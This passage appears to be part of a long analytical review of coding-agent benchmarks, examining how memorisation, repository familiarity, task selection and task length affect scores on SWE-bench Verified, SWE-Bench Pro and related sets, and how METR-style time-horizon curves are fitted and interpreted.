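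The share of flagged tasks gives a rough upper limit on how much memorisation raises the score. If Claude Mythos Preview had passed every flagged task and would have failed them all without memory, its score would be 8 to 15 points too high. But the screen can flag tasks where memory didn't help and miss tasks where it did. In one flagged case, the model worked out, built and tested its own solution before reproducing the reference patch's helper functions, so memory probably didn't help it pass. The screen could miss a patch like the one with `edit_only`, where one remembered name decides the result but the rest of the code looks original.

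At the reference setting, the screen also flagged at least 8% of Pro's tasks as suspect, which suggests that memorisation affects Pro as well as Verified. If memorisation raises both scores by similar amounts, it explains little of the gap between them.

A footnote in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* announcement states that the model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 "holds" when tasks suspected of being memorised are excluded. The footnote gives no numbers, so we can't use it to estimate how many points memorisation adds.

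Scale AI's check for memorised solutions in a newer set of tasks doesn't measure how much memorisation raises scores. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) compared successful patches with the reference patches for refactoring tasks, in which an agent reorganises code without changing what it does. It measured overlap as the number of added lines the two patches share, divided by the number of distinct added lines across both. The average overlap was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On tasks that asked for new tests, it was between 0.08 and 0.11.

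For two refactoring patches of equal length, a score of 0.51 means that about two-thirds of the added lines are the same, and 0.35 means about half. Raghavendra and colleagues understate this similarity by reading the scores as a third to a half of the added lines. The overlap is weak evidence of memorisation, because refactoring often consists of moving existing lines to a new place. But the scores are averages, so they can't rule out a few near-copies. The low scores for test writing are more reassuring.

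### Scores on fresh issues

Benchmarks such as SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live keep adding recent GitHub issues, so they always include some that a given model can't have seen. Scores on those issues can be much lower. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini in the same scaffold on SWE-bench Verified and on 110 SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026, all newer than the model. It solved 46.8% of the Verified tasks and 17.3% of the SWE-rebench tasks, a difference of 29.5 points with a margin of error of about eight.

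Task selection, as well as memorisation, probably helps explain this gap. Verified contains only tasks that passed a strict review by human developers, while an automated pipeline collects the tasks for SWE-rebench. GPT-4o scored about half as high on the full SWE-bench as on Verified, although the tasks in both came from the same repositories and years. If GPT-5.4-mini's score fell by the same proportion, it would drop to about 23%, which is within the margin of error of its score on the fresh tasks, without any difference in memorisation. The comparison is crude because the models and the unscreened sets both differ, but it shows that task selection can greatly affect scores.

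GPT-5.4-mini also needed more actions on the fresh tasks, 15.8 per task compared with 11.3 on Verified, and processed more than twice as much text. Either harder tasks or the loss of remembered shortcuts could explain this. Chen and colleagues got better evidence by disguising the repositories in Verified, which lowered the same agent's score by 11.2 points. If the disguise removed most of what the model remembered, memory and repository familiarity together account for about 11 points of the 29.5-point gap, and other differences for about 18.

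Prathifkumar and colleagues used a different measure and found a large gap on fresh issues. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which files a fix would change, without letting them open any file. In one version the models saw the issue and a list of the repository's files, and in the other they saw only the issue. The table gives the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. BeetleBox is another collection of GitHub issues, and the researchers used five of its Python projects, none of which are in Verified.

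| Task set | All files right, with list | At least one right, with list | All files right, issue only | At least one right, issue only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 73.0% | 82.4% | 63.2% | 71.0% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 44.0% | 81.7% | 19.3% | 38.5% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 22.0% | 70.0% | 8.0% | 30.0% |
| BeetleBox | 17.6% | 59.8% | 12.0% | 44.6% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues conclude that the models had probably seen many of the Verified tasks. But when given the file list, the model found at least one correct file about as often on the January 2025 tasks as on Verified. It did worse on the January 2025 tasks only when it had to find every correct file. The two rates are close on Verified, as they would be if most fixes there change a single file, but far apart on the January 2025 tasks. Much of the gap in the first column therefore probably comes from fixes that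 change more files.

Without the list, a gap of more than 30 points remains even for a single file, and larger fixes don't explain it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had clearly learned more about where things are in the Verified repositories, but it could have learned this from the projects as well as from the tasks. Neither model had to fix anything, so the results don't show how many points this added to the pass rate.

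Scores can differ widely between fresh task sets for reasons other than memorisation. Both SWE-rebench sets in the table are newer than November 2024, the training cutoff that Prathifkumar and colleagues give, so the model should have memorised neither. Yet with the file list, the share of tasks on which it found every file fell from 44% on one set to 22% on the other, more than chance would easily explain. Broken tasks, like those OpenAI found in Pro, can add to such differences.

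A benchmark that adds tasks every month allows a better test, which compares two models with different training cutoffs. Issues from between the two cutoffs could be in only the newer model's training data, and later issues can't be in either model's. If the newer model's lead is bigger on the earlier issues than on the later ones, memorisation is a likely reason, because a month of unusually hard or badly graded tasks would lower both models' scores. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Prathifkumar and colleagues could make this comparison, because all their fresh tasks were newer than all their models. The test might still underestimate the effect on Verified, because its solutions have spread across the web as benchmark answers as well as through the projects' own histories.

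## Do agents do worse in repositories they do not know?

Knowing a repository can help an agent find the faulty code faster, even when the issue is newer than the agent's model. In a project of several hundred thousand lines, finding the code can take longer than fixing it.

One Verified task concerns `get_FOO_display()`, a method that Django creates automatically for some data fields, with the field's name in place of FOO. According to the issue, Django overwrites a developer's own version of this method. In a run that Chen and colleagues describe, the agent listed the repository's contents and then searched one folder, `django/db/models/`, for the method's name. The search returned two files, one of which contained the line that installs the method without checking whether the developer has already written one.

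A programmer with years of Django experience would have gone to the same folder. That knowledge is a real skill when working on Django, but it doesn't help with a company's private code.

### Naming the file without seeing any code

Liang and colleagues tested how well models know where files are in a repository. They gave ten models the repository's name and the text of an issue, but no code or list of files, and asked for the path of one file to edit. An answer was correct if it exactly matched the path of any file in the reference patch. OpenAI's o3 did best on Verified, at 76%.

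In 27% of the Verified tasks, the issue text contains a path or import statement that reveals the location, so Liang and colleagues also scored the remaining tasks separately. They repeated the test on several other groups of tasks. The table shows the results from the paper's charts, averaged over the ten models.

| Task set | Tasks | Best model | Average | Average without path hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
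| Verified | 500 | 76% | 67% | 59% |
| Sample from the rest of SWE-bench | 200 | 71% | 64% | 57% |
| Newer issues, same repositories | 217 | 59% | 50% | 39% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 56% | 50% | 37% |
| Eleven C# repositories | 75 | 36% | 25% | 12% |

Liang and colleagues compare Verified with the seven other projects, which include NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, and conclude that the models are biased towards the twelve SWE-bench repositories. But the two groups differ in their tasks as well as their repositories. The newer issues come from the same twelve repositories as Verified, yet the models did no better on them than on the other projects. Four of the ten models scored higher on the newer issues, four scored higher on the other projects, and two scored the same.

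The paper's text and charts give different numbers for these two groups. The text gives 50% to 68% for the newer issues and at most 53% for the other projects. If the text were right, the models would have learned more about the SWE-bench repositories than about other popular ones. The charts are probably more reliable, because they give a value for each model and because the separate chart for tasks without path hints shows the same pattern.

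The average drop of 17 points from Verified to the newer issues can't come from a change of repository. OpenAI screened Verified for clear issue texts, but this explains little of the drop, since the models did almost as well on the unscreened rest of SWE-bench. The remaining explanation is the age of the tasks. A model may remember old issues and their fixes, but its knowledge of the repository also goes out of date as developers move and add files. The drop is therefore mostly evidence of task memory, and partly of outdated knowledge of the repository.

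The comparison with the other popular projects can't show how much familiarity helps, because models have also been trained on a lot of NumPy and pandas code. The lowest scores come from the C# repositories, which have about as many code files as the Python ones and longer issue texts. In the 64 C# tasks without path hints, the models named a correct file only 12% of the time. These projects may appear less in the models' training data, but the language is different too, and 64 tasks is a small sample.

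### Writing a fix with most of the code out of sight

Naming a file is only the first step of a task. In *The Recall Trap*, Adkins and Trapaidze (2026) asked models to write a complete fix for each Verified task from the issue and 12 short code snippets chosen by a search program (about 1,500 tokens in all). The models could not open any files and had to write the patch in one answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still solved 39.2% of the tasks when each snippet came from a different file, and 46.8% when several could come from the same file.

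Adkins and Trapaidze sorted the tasks in the first of these runs by how much of the relevant code the model had seen.

| What the snippets contained | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the file that the developers changed | 60 | 15.0% |
| Parts of that file, but not the changed lines | 359 | 37.3% |
| All the changed lines | 78 | 67.9% |

Seeing the right lines is clearly correlated with success, so a model that can find them quickly has an advantage. More surprisingly, in the first two rows, the model solved about 140 tasks without being shown the lines the developers had changed, even though it had to quote existing code exactly to edit it in this set-up. Some of those fixes may have changed different lines, and some issues quote the relevant code. But the model probably supplied part of the code from memory of the repository or the task.

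Adkins and Trapaidze found a correlation of only about 0.12 between a repository's GitHub stars and how much GPT-5.6 Sol gained from seeing several snippets from the same file. The gain was 7.6 points overall, 9 points for astropy, with about 4,000 stars, and 10 points for scikit-learn, with about 60,000. Users give stars to projects they like, so stars are a rough measure of how often a model has seen a repository's code. One might therefore expect a stronger correlation if more code from the right file helped by triggering the model's memory of the rest.

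This is weak evidence against one way familiarity could raise scores. Verified has only 12 repositories, so a measured correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.65. All 12 are also popular, as Adkins and Trapaidze point out, so a benefit common to all of them would not show up in the correlation. And the test measures the gain from better snippets, which could stay the same even if familiarity raised scores in both conditions.

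### Disguising a familiar repository

Chen and colleagues kept the tasks and changed how the repository looked. Their system, SchrodingerRepo, makes four kinds of change, none of which should affect what the program does or what the agent has to fix:

1. A language model rewords the issue, and a second model checks that no requirement has been lost.
2. A translation program renames the project's folders, files, classes and functions.
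3. A third program shuffles the order of functions and classes within a file, as far as the code allows.
4. An agent rewrites the code around the bug in a different style but leaves the bug in place.

The renaming works part by part, so related names stay related. For example, Django's `QuerySet` can become `LedgerSuite`, and then every other name that contains `Query` gets `Ledger` instead. Names from Python itself and from outside libraries stay as they are. The program translates everything the agent reads into the new names and translates the agent's commands back before they run, so the files on disk don't change.

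For the third and fourth changes, Chen and colleagues ran the project's tests to confirm that the code still worked and still had the bug. Human reviewers also checked 100 tasks for each kind of change. Each agent then attempted the tasks under three different disguises, and the scores below are averages over those runs.

| Model | Original | All four changes | Loss | Issue reworded | Names changed | Order changed | Code rewritten |
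|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | – | – | – | – |

The last four columns give the loss in points from each change alone. Chen and colleagues tested the changes separately on three models, and new names lowered scores the most for all three. Rewording the issue barely lowered them, so the agents were not relying on the exact text of a familiar issue. The separate losses don't add up to the loss from all four changes together. For DeepSeek-v4-Flash, they sum to 11.6 points, almost twice the combined loss.

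Gemini's loss of 14.4 points is not comparable with the others because, to save money, Chen and colleagues ran it only on the 300 tasks with the clearest signs that models had memorised them. The models run on the full benchmark lost between 6.0 and 11.2 points. Reordering and rewriting may also have larger effects than the small ones measured, because Chen and colleagues changed only the files that the reference patch edits and left the rest of the repository in its familiar order and style.

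The agents scored lower when the repositories' familiar names and layouts were disguised, but they still solved most of the tasks they had solved before. DeepSeek-v4-Flash kept about 92% of its original score and GPT-5.4-mini about 76%.

### What the agents did differently

The disguise increased the agents' effort more than it reduced their success. DeepSeek-v4-Flash went from 46 actions per task to 100, and GPT-5.4-mini from 11 to 20. Between 82% and 84% of the extra actions were exploration, which means the agent moved between folders, searched, read files or ran small pieces of code to see what they did. Few were edits or tests. Exploration probably takes up a large share of an ordinary run too, so the percentage alone isn't proof that the agents were lost.

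The run on `get_FOO_display()` shows the change more clearly. The renaming changed the folder `django/db/models/` to `storage_engine/object_models/`, and the agent no longer went straight to it. It listed all the Python files, looked through the top folders, searched both code and tests, and read the surrounding code to make sure it had found the right method. It took 217 actions, compared with 37 under the original names, and ended with the same patch.

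An agent with enough actions to explore a repository can therefore make up for much of what it doesn't know. DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which explored the most, lost the fewest points. But all these agents could take up to 250 actions, while Scale AI's public leaderboard for SWE-Bench Pro includes some results from runs limited to 50 turns. With a limit that low, agents could lose many more points in an unfamiliar repository, because they would run out of turns before they found the code. Tighter limits and unfamiliar code may therefore each account for some of the 2025 losses attributed to the other.

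### Did the disguise make the tasks harder?

Renaming could lower scores even for an agent that had never seen Django, because it can remove meaning as well as familiarity. Changing `QuerySet`, a helpful name for a set of results from a database query, to `LedgerSuite` might send a reader looking for accounting code.

Chen and colleagues therefore disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, whereas on older tasks the disguise had lowered its score by 11.2 points. They conclude that the disguise does not itself make tasks harder, and that the losses on Verified come from the removal of familiar cues.

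Nineteen solved tasks are too few to support that conclusion. On Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about 24% fewer tasks with the disguise. The same proportional drop from 19 would be four or five tasks, or about four percentage points. If the result had changed on ten of the 110 tasks between the two conditions, five in each direction, the margin of error on the difference would be between five and six points, so a four-point loss could easily go unnoticed. The 19 tasks are also likely to be the easiest of the 110, and may need little searching whatever the names are. This control used only one model, the one that took the fewest actions per task.

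The number of actions is better evidence because it covers all 110 tasks, not just the solved ones. On the new tasks, the disguise raised it by 8%, from 15.8 to 17.1, compared with 76% on Verified. If the increase came only from confusing names, the agent should have had to explore much more on both sets. But the repositories are different, and a smaller or simpler project would be easier to search whatever names it used.

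Chen and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that the extra effort on the new tasks was greatest in widely used, long-established repositories. This result is the most directly relevant to familiarity, because the model could have known those projects well without having seen the tasks.

Other results suggest that lost meaning does play a part. In Bisharat and colleagues' TLA+ experiment, renaming lowered scores by about five points on tasks that the model had certainly never seen. Chen and colleagues also tried their disguise on SWE-QA, a benchmark of questions about how a repository works, using 144 questions on three projects, Conan, Reflex and Streamlink. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 70.4 to 65.7 out of 100, and new names alone accounted for about four points. No old patch could have helped the model answer these questions, so the fall must come from lost familiarity, lost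 meaning or both. DeepSeek-v4-Flash's score fell by only half a point, but it needed 43% more actions.

A cleaner test would disguise new issues from Django, sympy and the other old repositories. Models know those projects well but can't remember fixes for new issues, so task memory could not explain a drop in score. Disguising a second group of new issues, from obscure projects, would show how much of the drop comes from the confusing names. Without such a test, the 6 to 11 points lost on Verified combine the effects of task memory, repository familiarity and helpful names.

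### Public code against startups' code

SWE-Bench Pro allows a comparison without disguising the repositories, because its commercial set uses startups' code that models are very unlikely to have been trained on. In 2025, Deng and colleagues ran five models on the public and commercial sets. On average, the models solved 16.4% of the public tasks and 11.1% of the commercial ones, a drop of about five points, or about a third.

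The four leading models of 2026 with comparable scores on both boards average 56.9% and 46.7%. The drop is about ten points, which is less than a fifth of the higher score. So newer agents keep more of their performance on code they can't have seen, as one would expect if they had become better at exploring.

The leaderboards for the benchmark by Deng and colleagues also show a much larger drop for Claude Opus 4.5, from 45.9% on the public set to 23.4% on the commercial set. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, dropped only 4.8 points. Different limits for the public and commercial runs could explain this difference, as they may for Claude Sonnet 4, so it is risky to attribute the 22.5-point drop to unfamiliar code.

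Even the drops between comparable runs have other possible causes. Deng and colleagues describe the private repositories in the commercial set as having complex build systems, many layers of dependencies and extensive testing frameworks. These would slow down an agent whether or not the code was public. The mix of programming languages may also differ. On the public set, models generally did better in Python and Go than in JavaScript and TypeScript, but Deng and colleagues publish no breakdown by language for the commercial set.

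The task descriptions and tests could also differ in quality between the public and private sets. For a public project, the writers of Pro's task descriptions could often draw on a long discussion of each issue, but a small startup may have left only a short commit message. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken comes from the public set, and outsiders can't check the private one. If a larger share of the private tasks is broken, scores would be lower there even if unfamiliar code had no effect.

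A ten-point drop could also arise because the startups' repositories happened, by chance, to be harder. If an agent's pass rates vary between repositories with a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between an average over 11 repositories and one over 18 has a margin of error of about 11 points. Every model shows a drop, but this does little to rule out chance, since they all worked on the same repositories.

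The held-out part of Pro, which contains unreleased tasks from other open-source projects, could partly answer this question. Models could have seen those projects, and even the original fixes, in training, but not the benchmark's task descriptions. A drop from the public set to the held-out set would suggest that models had learned from the published benchmark. A further drop from the held-out set to the commercial set would be better evidence about private code. Scale AI has the tasks needed for this comparison but has not published the held-out scores.

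Private code is also partly familiar to a model. Startups usually build on public frameworks such as Django or React, and a model that knows the framework can guess much of the layout. On the commercial set, a model can't rely on knowing the particular project, but it can still use its knowledge of the framework. Chen and colleagues hid Django's own names, which took away the framework knowledge itself. The two experiments could therefore show different drops in score even if both were perfectly controlled.

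### Benchmarks from inside companies

Some companies now test agents on their own code. Databricks (2026), which makes data and AI software, evaluates coding agents on its codebase of several million lines to improve the cost and performance of its engineering work. Such a test shows a company how well an agent works in the repository where it will be used. But the company can't tell whether unfamiliar code caused a low score, because the test has no matching set of tasks in code that the model knows.

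The same problem affects Real-SWE, the benchmark of ten tasks from licensed business code on which Claude Fable 5.1 reached 38.8%. Agents had to follow each company's own rules and habits, which no model could have learned from public code. Pro may test this kind of unfamiliarity less, because its task descriptions list detailed requirements. But Specific Labs also chose complex tasks for Real-SWE, with changes that often span several services, so a low score could come from either unfamiliarity or complexity.

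Specific Labs ran eight combinations of model and scaffold on ten tasks, eight times each, for a total of 640 attempts. The best combination scored 38.8%, or 31 successes in 80 attempts. Repeating each task reduces the effect of luck in a single run, but the sample is still only ten tasks. If an agent's success rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 40 points, its average over ten tasks has a margin of error of about 25 points.

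## How fast does success fall as tasks get longer?

Pro's tasks are much larger than Verified's. About a third of the fixes in Verified change only one or two lines, while fixes in Pro change an average of 107 lines across four files. If agents fail more often on larger tasks, task size could explain much of the drop in scores from Verified to Pro.

The average probably overstates the size of a typical Pro task. Deng and colleagues write that over 100 tasks need more than 100 changed lines. If the number of such tasks is close to 100, most Pro tasks are smaller than the average, and a minority of very large patches pulls it up.

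Estimates of human working time also differ widely. The developers who screened Verified estimated that only about 50 of its tasks would take more than an hour, while Deng and colleagues write that Pro's tasks may take a professional hours to days. Both estimates are judgements made without timing people at work.

The repair of Pro gives a clue to how long its tasks really take. Dan and colleagues report that 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the repair. The engineers assessed the flaws that automated audits had flagged in 200 tasks, and edited the instructions of 69 of them. A second engineer then checked each edited set of instructions by writing a solution from the text alone. If the 404 hours include writing those 69 solutions, each took less than six hours on average. The flagged tasks may not be typical, but this suggests that Pro's tasks take hours rather than days.

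### Four kinds of length

The number of lines and files changed in the developers' finished patch is an imperfect measure of how long a task takes. Renaming a function used throughout a project can change hundreds of lines in a few minutes, while a one-line fix can take a day of debugging.

Measuring task length in human hours accounts for the reading, testing and false starts that don't appear in the patch. But the hours depend on who does the task, since a maintainer may fix in ten minutes what takes a newcomer an afternoon.

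The number of steps a task takes depends on the agent, and even on the names in the code, as the renaming experiment by Chen and colleagues showed. Agents also take more steps when they are lost, so a long run can be a sign of failure as well as a cause of it.

### Large and small tasks in the same benchmark

Comparing small and large tasks within one benchmark keeps the grader and the repositories nearly the same. An agent with a 70% pass rate on Verified solves 350 of the 500 tasks. Even if those include all 161 tasks with one- or two-line fixes, the agent still solved 189 of the other 339, or 56%. Leaving out the smallest fixes, as Pro does, therefore lowers a score of 70% by at most 14 points, while the drop from Verified to Pro was nearly 50 points.

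This calculation doesn't cover very large tasks, because Verified has hardly any. About 50 of its 500 tasks have time estimates of more than an hour, and the best agents can now solve many of these. Claude Fable 5 failed only 25 of the 500 tasks, so it must have solved at least about half of the longer ones.

Deng and colleagues chart the 2025 models' pass rates on Pro by the number of lines and files changed. The groups with the largest patches (more than 500 lines, or ten or more files) contain only about 20 to 30 tasks each. With 25 tasks and a pass rate of 23%, the margin of error is more than 16 points, too wide to show how quickly success falls for the largest patches. Patch size may also vary by repository, and pass rates on Pro differ greatly between repositories, so a gap between small and large patches could partly reflect which repositories they come from.

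In 2026, Claude Opus 5 failed four of the 642 tasks in the repaired Pro. If 20 very large tasks remain in that set and all four failures were among them, Opus 5 would still have solved 80% of them. Patch size therefore can't have a large effect for this model within Pro's range, whatever its effect was in 2025.

### From human working time to a time horizon

The best data on task length come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. It measures length in human working time and calculates an agent's time horizon in four steps, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains:

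1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt a task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
2. An agent attempts the task six times under generally the same instructions, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the logarithm of task length.
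4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon. METR also reports the point at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is logistic, which means that a straight line describes the logarithm of the odds of success. With p for the success rate and t for the task length, the formula is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The number α reflects the agent's ability, and β is the rate at which success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR figures that put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. Its odds of success are therefore 4 to 1 on 25-minute tasks and 1 to 1 on 137-minute tasks. The longer tasks are about five and a half times as long, or nearly two and a half doublings, so each doubling of length multiplies GPT-5's odds by about 0.57.

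On this curve, GPT-5 would solve 86% of 15-minute tasks, 78% of half-hour tasks and 66% of one-hour tasks. This roughly fits its score of over 70% on Verified, where most tasks take less than an hour.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The agent's 50% success rate at that length is an average over tasks that can differ enormously in difficulty for it. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

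The curve can also fit badly. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes, but *How to game the METR plot* points out that the model solved almost 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours, which suggests a longer horizon. The model solved none of the tasks that took two to four hours, and those failures pulled the whole curve down.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. They estimated from the data how difficulty grows with the time a task takes humans, without assuming a straight line. Difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time outside that range. Difficulty therefore rises much more from 30 minutes to five hours than from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

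If the same holds for fixing issues, many Verified tasks probably fall in or near the flat stretch, where a longer task is hardly more difficult. If Pro's tasks take several hours, they would be on the steep part, and agents' scores would drop more from Verified to Pro than GPT-5's average slope suggests.

### The newest horizons and their uncertainty

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, more than twice Claude Opus 4.5's roughly five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, says the interval is wide because the suite has few very long tasks and METR has only a guess at how long many of those take humans.

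In the January version of its task suite, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. In May, it added a warning that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. A month later, it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and reported that they were not hard enough to set an upper limit on the model's ability (METR, 2026).

METR published an update with longer tasks on November 20 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. A work week is about 17 times GPT-5's horizon.

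The growth rate is better established than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with different treatments of the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons moved much more:

- METR averages only the successful human attempts. Taking the failed ones into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.
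- If all the human times are wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The statistical method also affects horizon estimates, and the effect grows as agents' horizons approach the length of the suite's longest tasks. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, its estimated 50% horizons fell by up to 20% for recent models and changed less for earlier ones.

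### Does every extra hour carry the same risk?

A simpler model describes the same kind of data with a single number per agent. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. This is called a constant-hazard model, and it works like radioactive decay. With h for the agent's half-life and t for the task length:

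success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

The half-life is the same as the 50% time horizon. An agent that solves half of all two-hour tasks would solve 84% of half-hour tasks (0.5^0.25). It would solve 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks, because each additional two hours of task length halves its success rate.

The version of the paper on the website of Forethought, a research organisation, gives one reason to expect this pattern. A task may consist of a series of steps, where failing any one of them ends the attempt. If each step has a 99% chance of success, an agent gets through 69 steps half the time and 138 steps a quarter of the time.

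Ord found that a half-life model, in which the success rate halves with each fixed increase in task length, fitted METR's early data reasonably well. But success on short tasks is lower than the model predicts. With a half-life of 137 minutes, GPT-5 should succeed on 80% of 44-minute tasks, but on METR's curve, its success rate falls to 80% at 25 minutes.

In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant hazard after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explains that Hamilton added a second number, k, which lets the risk of failure change with task length:

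success rate = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

This is the Weibull distribution, a standard model of survival times. When k is 1, the risk of failure is constant, and when k is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. With k at 0.6, GPT-5's 80% point would be about 21 minutes, closer to METR's 25 minutes.

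The table applies these curves to an agent that solves half of all two-hour tasks. The last row uses METR's logistic curve with GPT-5's slope.

| Curve | 7.5 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 8 hours | 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 96% | 84% | 50% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| Weibull, typical agent (k = 0.6) | 88% | 74% | 50% | 20% | 3% |
| Weibull, humans (k = 0.37) | 78% | 66% | 50% | 31% | 14% |
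| Logistic, GPT-5's slope | 91% | 76% | 50% | 24% | 9% |

The choice of curve affects how much of a benchmark gap one would attribute to task length. If one benchmark had half-hour tasks and the other eight-hour tasks, a constant hazard would give a 78-point drop for this agent, the agents' Weibull curve a 54-point drop, and the logistic curve a drop of about 52 points.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the risk of failure appear to fall, so a falling risk does not show that agents become more reliable as they work. The curves compare different tasks and don't show when each run went wrong. Suppose an agent's half-life is 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half, with a constant risk on each kind. Its overall success rate would be 74% at half an hour, 49% at two hours and 35% at eight hours. At eight hours, nearly all its successes would come from the second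 kind. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved a third and never solved another third, which suggests that such mixtures occur in practice.

The two-number curves fit METR's data about equally well but give very different estimates at very high reliability. The 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, is a twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on the logistic one. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve but considers the 99% horizon "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't report it, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

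### Long runs and long contexts

Longer tasks may be harder because the agent must process more text. A language model can process only a limited amount at once, its context window, and may reason poorly long before the window is full. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* tested this on tasks from Verified. OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano solved up to 31% of 100 tasks when working step by step in a scaffold. Successful runs typically stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, and runs with longer contexts succeeded less often.

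The experiment then required the models to write the patch in one answer instead of working in steps. They received about 64,000 tokens of text that included all the relevant files. GPT-5-nano solved none of the tasks, and Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open model, solved 7%. Since the models didn't have to find the right files, the failures must have had another cause.

The second set-up used longer text and also removed the tools, so either change or both could explain the fall from 31% to zero. Without tools, the models could not run the code or correct a mistake. Some of their patches failed because of malformed headers, which an agent that can test its patch would probably notice. A cleaner experiment would keep the tools and pad the context of the same tasks with irrelevant files. Both models are also small, so the results may not hold for the leading agents.

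Another explanation for the correlation between long runs and failure is that hard tasks make agents try for longer, and an agent that has gone wrong often keeps going. Dan and colleagues compared solved and failed runs of three open models on the repaired Pro. In the median failed run, each model wrote 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as in its median solved run with the same scaffold. Stopping the failed runs earlier would not have made them succeed.

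Running out of context was a serious problem for some models on the original Pro in 2025. Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 read the last 20 turns of each failed run and classify the cause of failure. For Claude Sonnet 4, 36% of failures involved context overflow and another 17% involved endless file reading. For Claude Opus 4.1, context problems explained only 7% of failures, and the largest group, 36%, were wrong solutions. For GPT-5, context problems accounted for about 1% of failures and trouble with tools for 62%.

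These shares are rough, because the classification covers more runs than the number of tasks each model failed. Even so, they make it unlikely that text length was the main limit on the two best models. Long tasks can also require more correct decisions, and Claude Opus 4.1's wrong solutions fit that explanation better.

### Tasks of days and weeks

Pro's tasks are short compared with software projects that take weeks. METR tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate research and development on leading projects lasting several weeks. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

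The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included more of this open-ended work. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". These statements are hard to reconcile unless a model can pass METR's bar without producing a design that its staff would use.

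A horizon of a work week applies to tasks whose results a program can check. A week of real work usually also includes deciding what to build and whether it is good enough, and success rates on checkable tasks may not carry over to those decisions. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the horizons on internal work were 33 and 41 times shorter. These ratios are less precise than they look, because Naam extrapolated the METR-style figures from a general index of AI ability instead of measuring the same models directly.

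### Can length explain the original gap on Pro?

The best agents now solve about 99% of Pro's 642 repaired tasks. Dan and colleagues changed many of the instructions and graders but none of the reference solutions, so the reference patches for these tasks are as long as they were in 2025. Current agents can therefore solve tasks of Pro's length. Length may still have lowered scores in 2025, because agents' time horizons were much shorter then.

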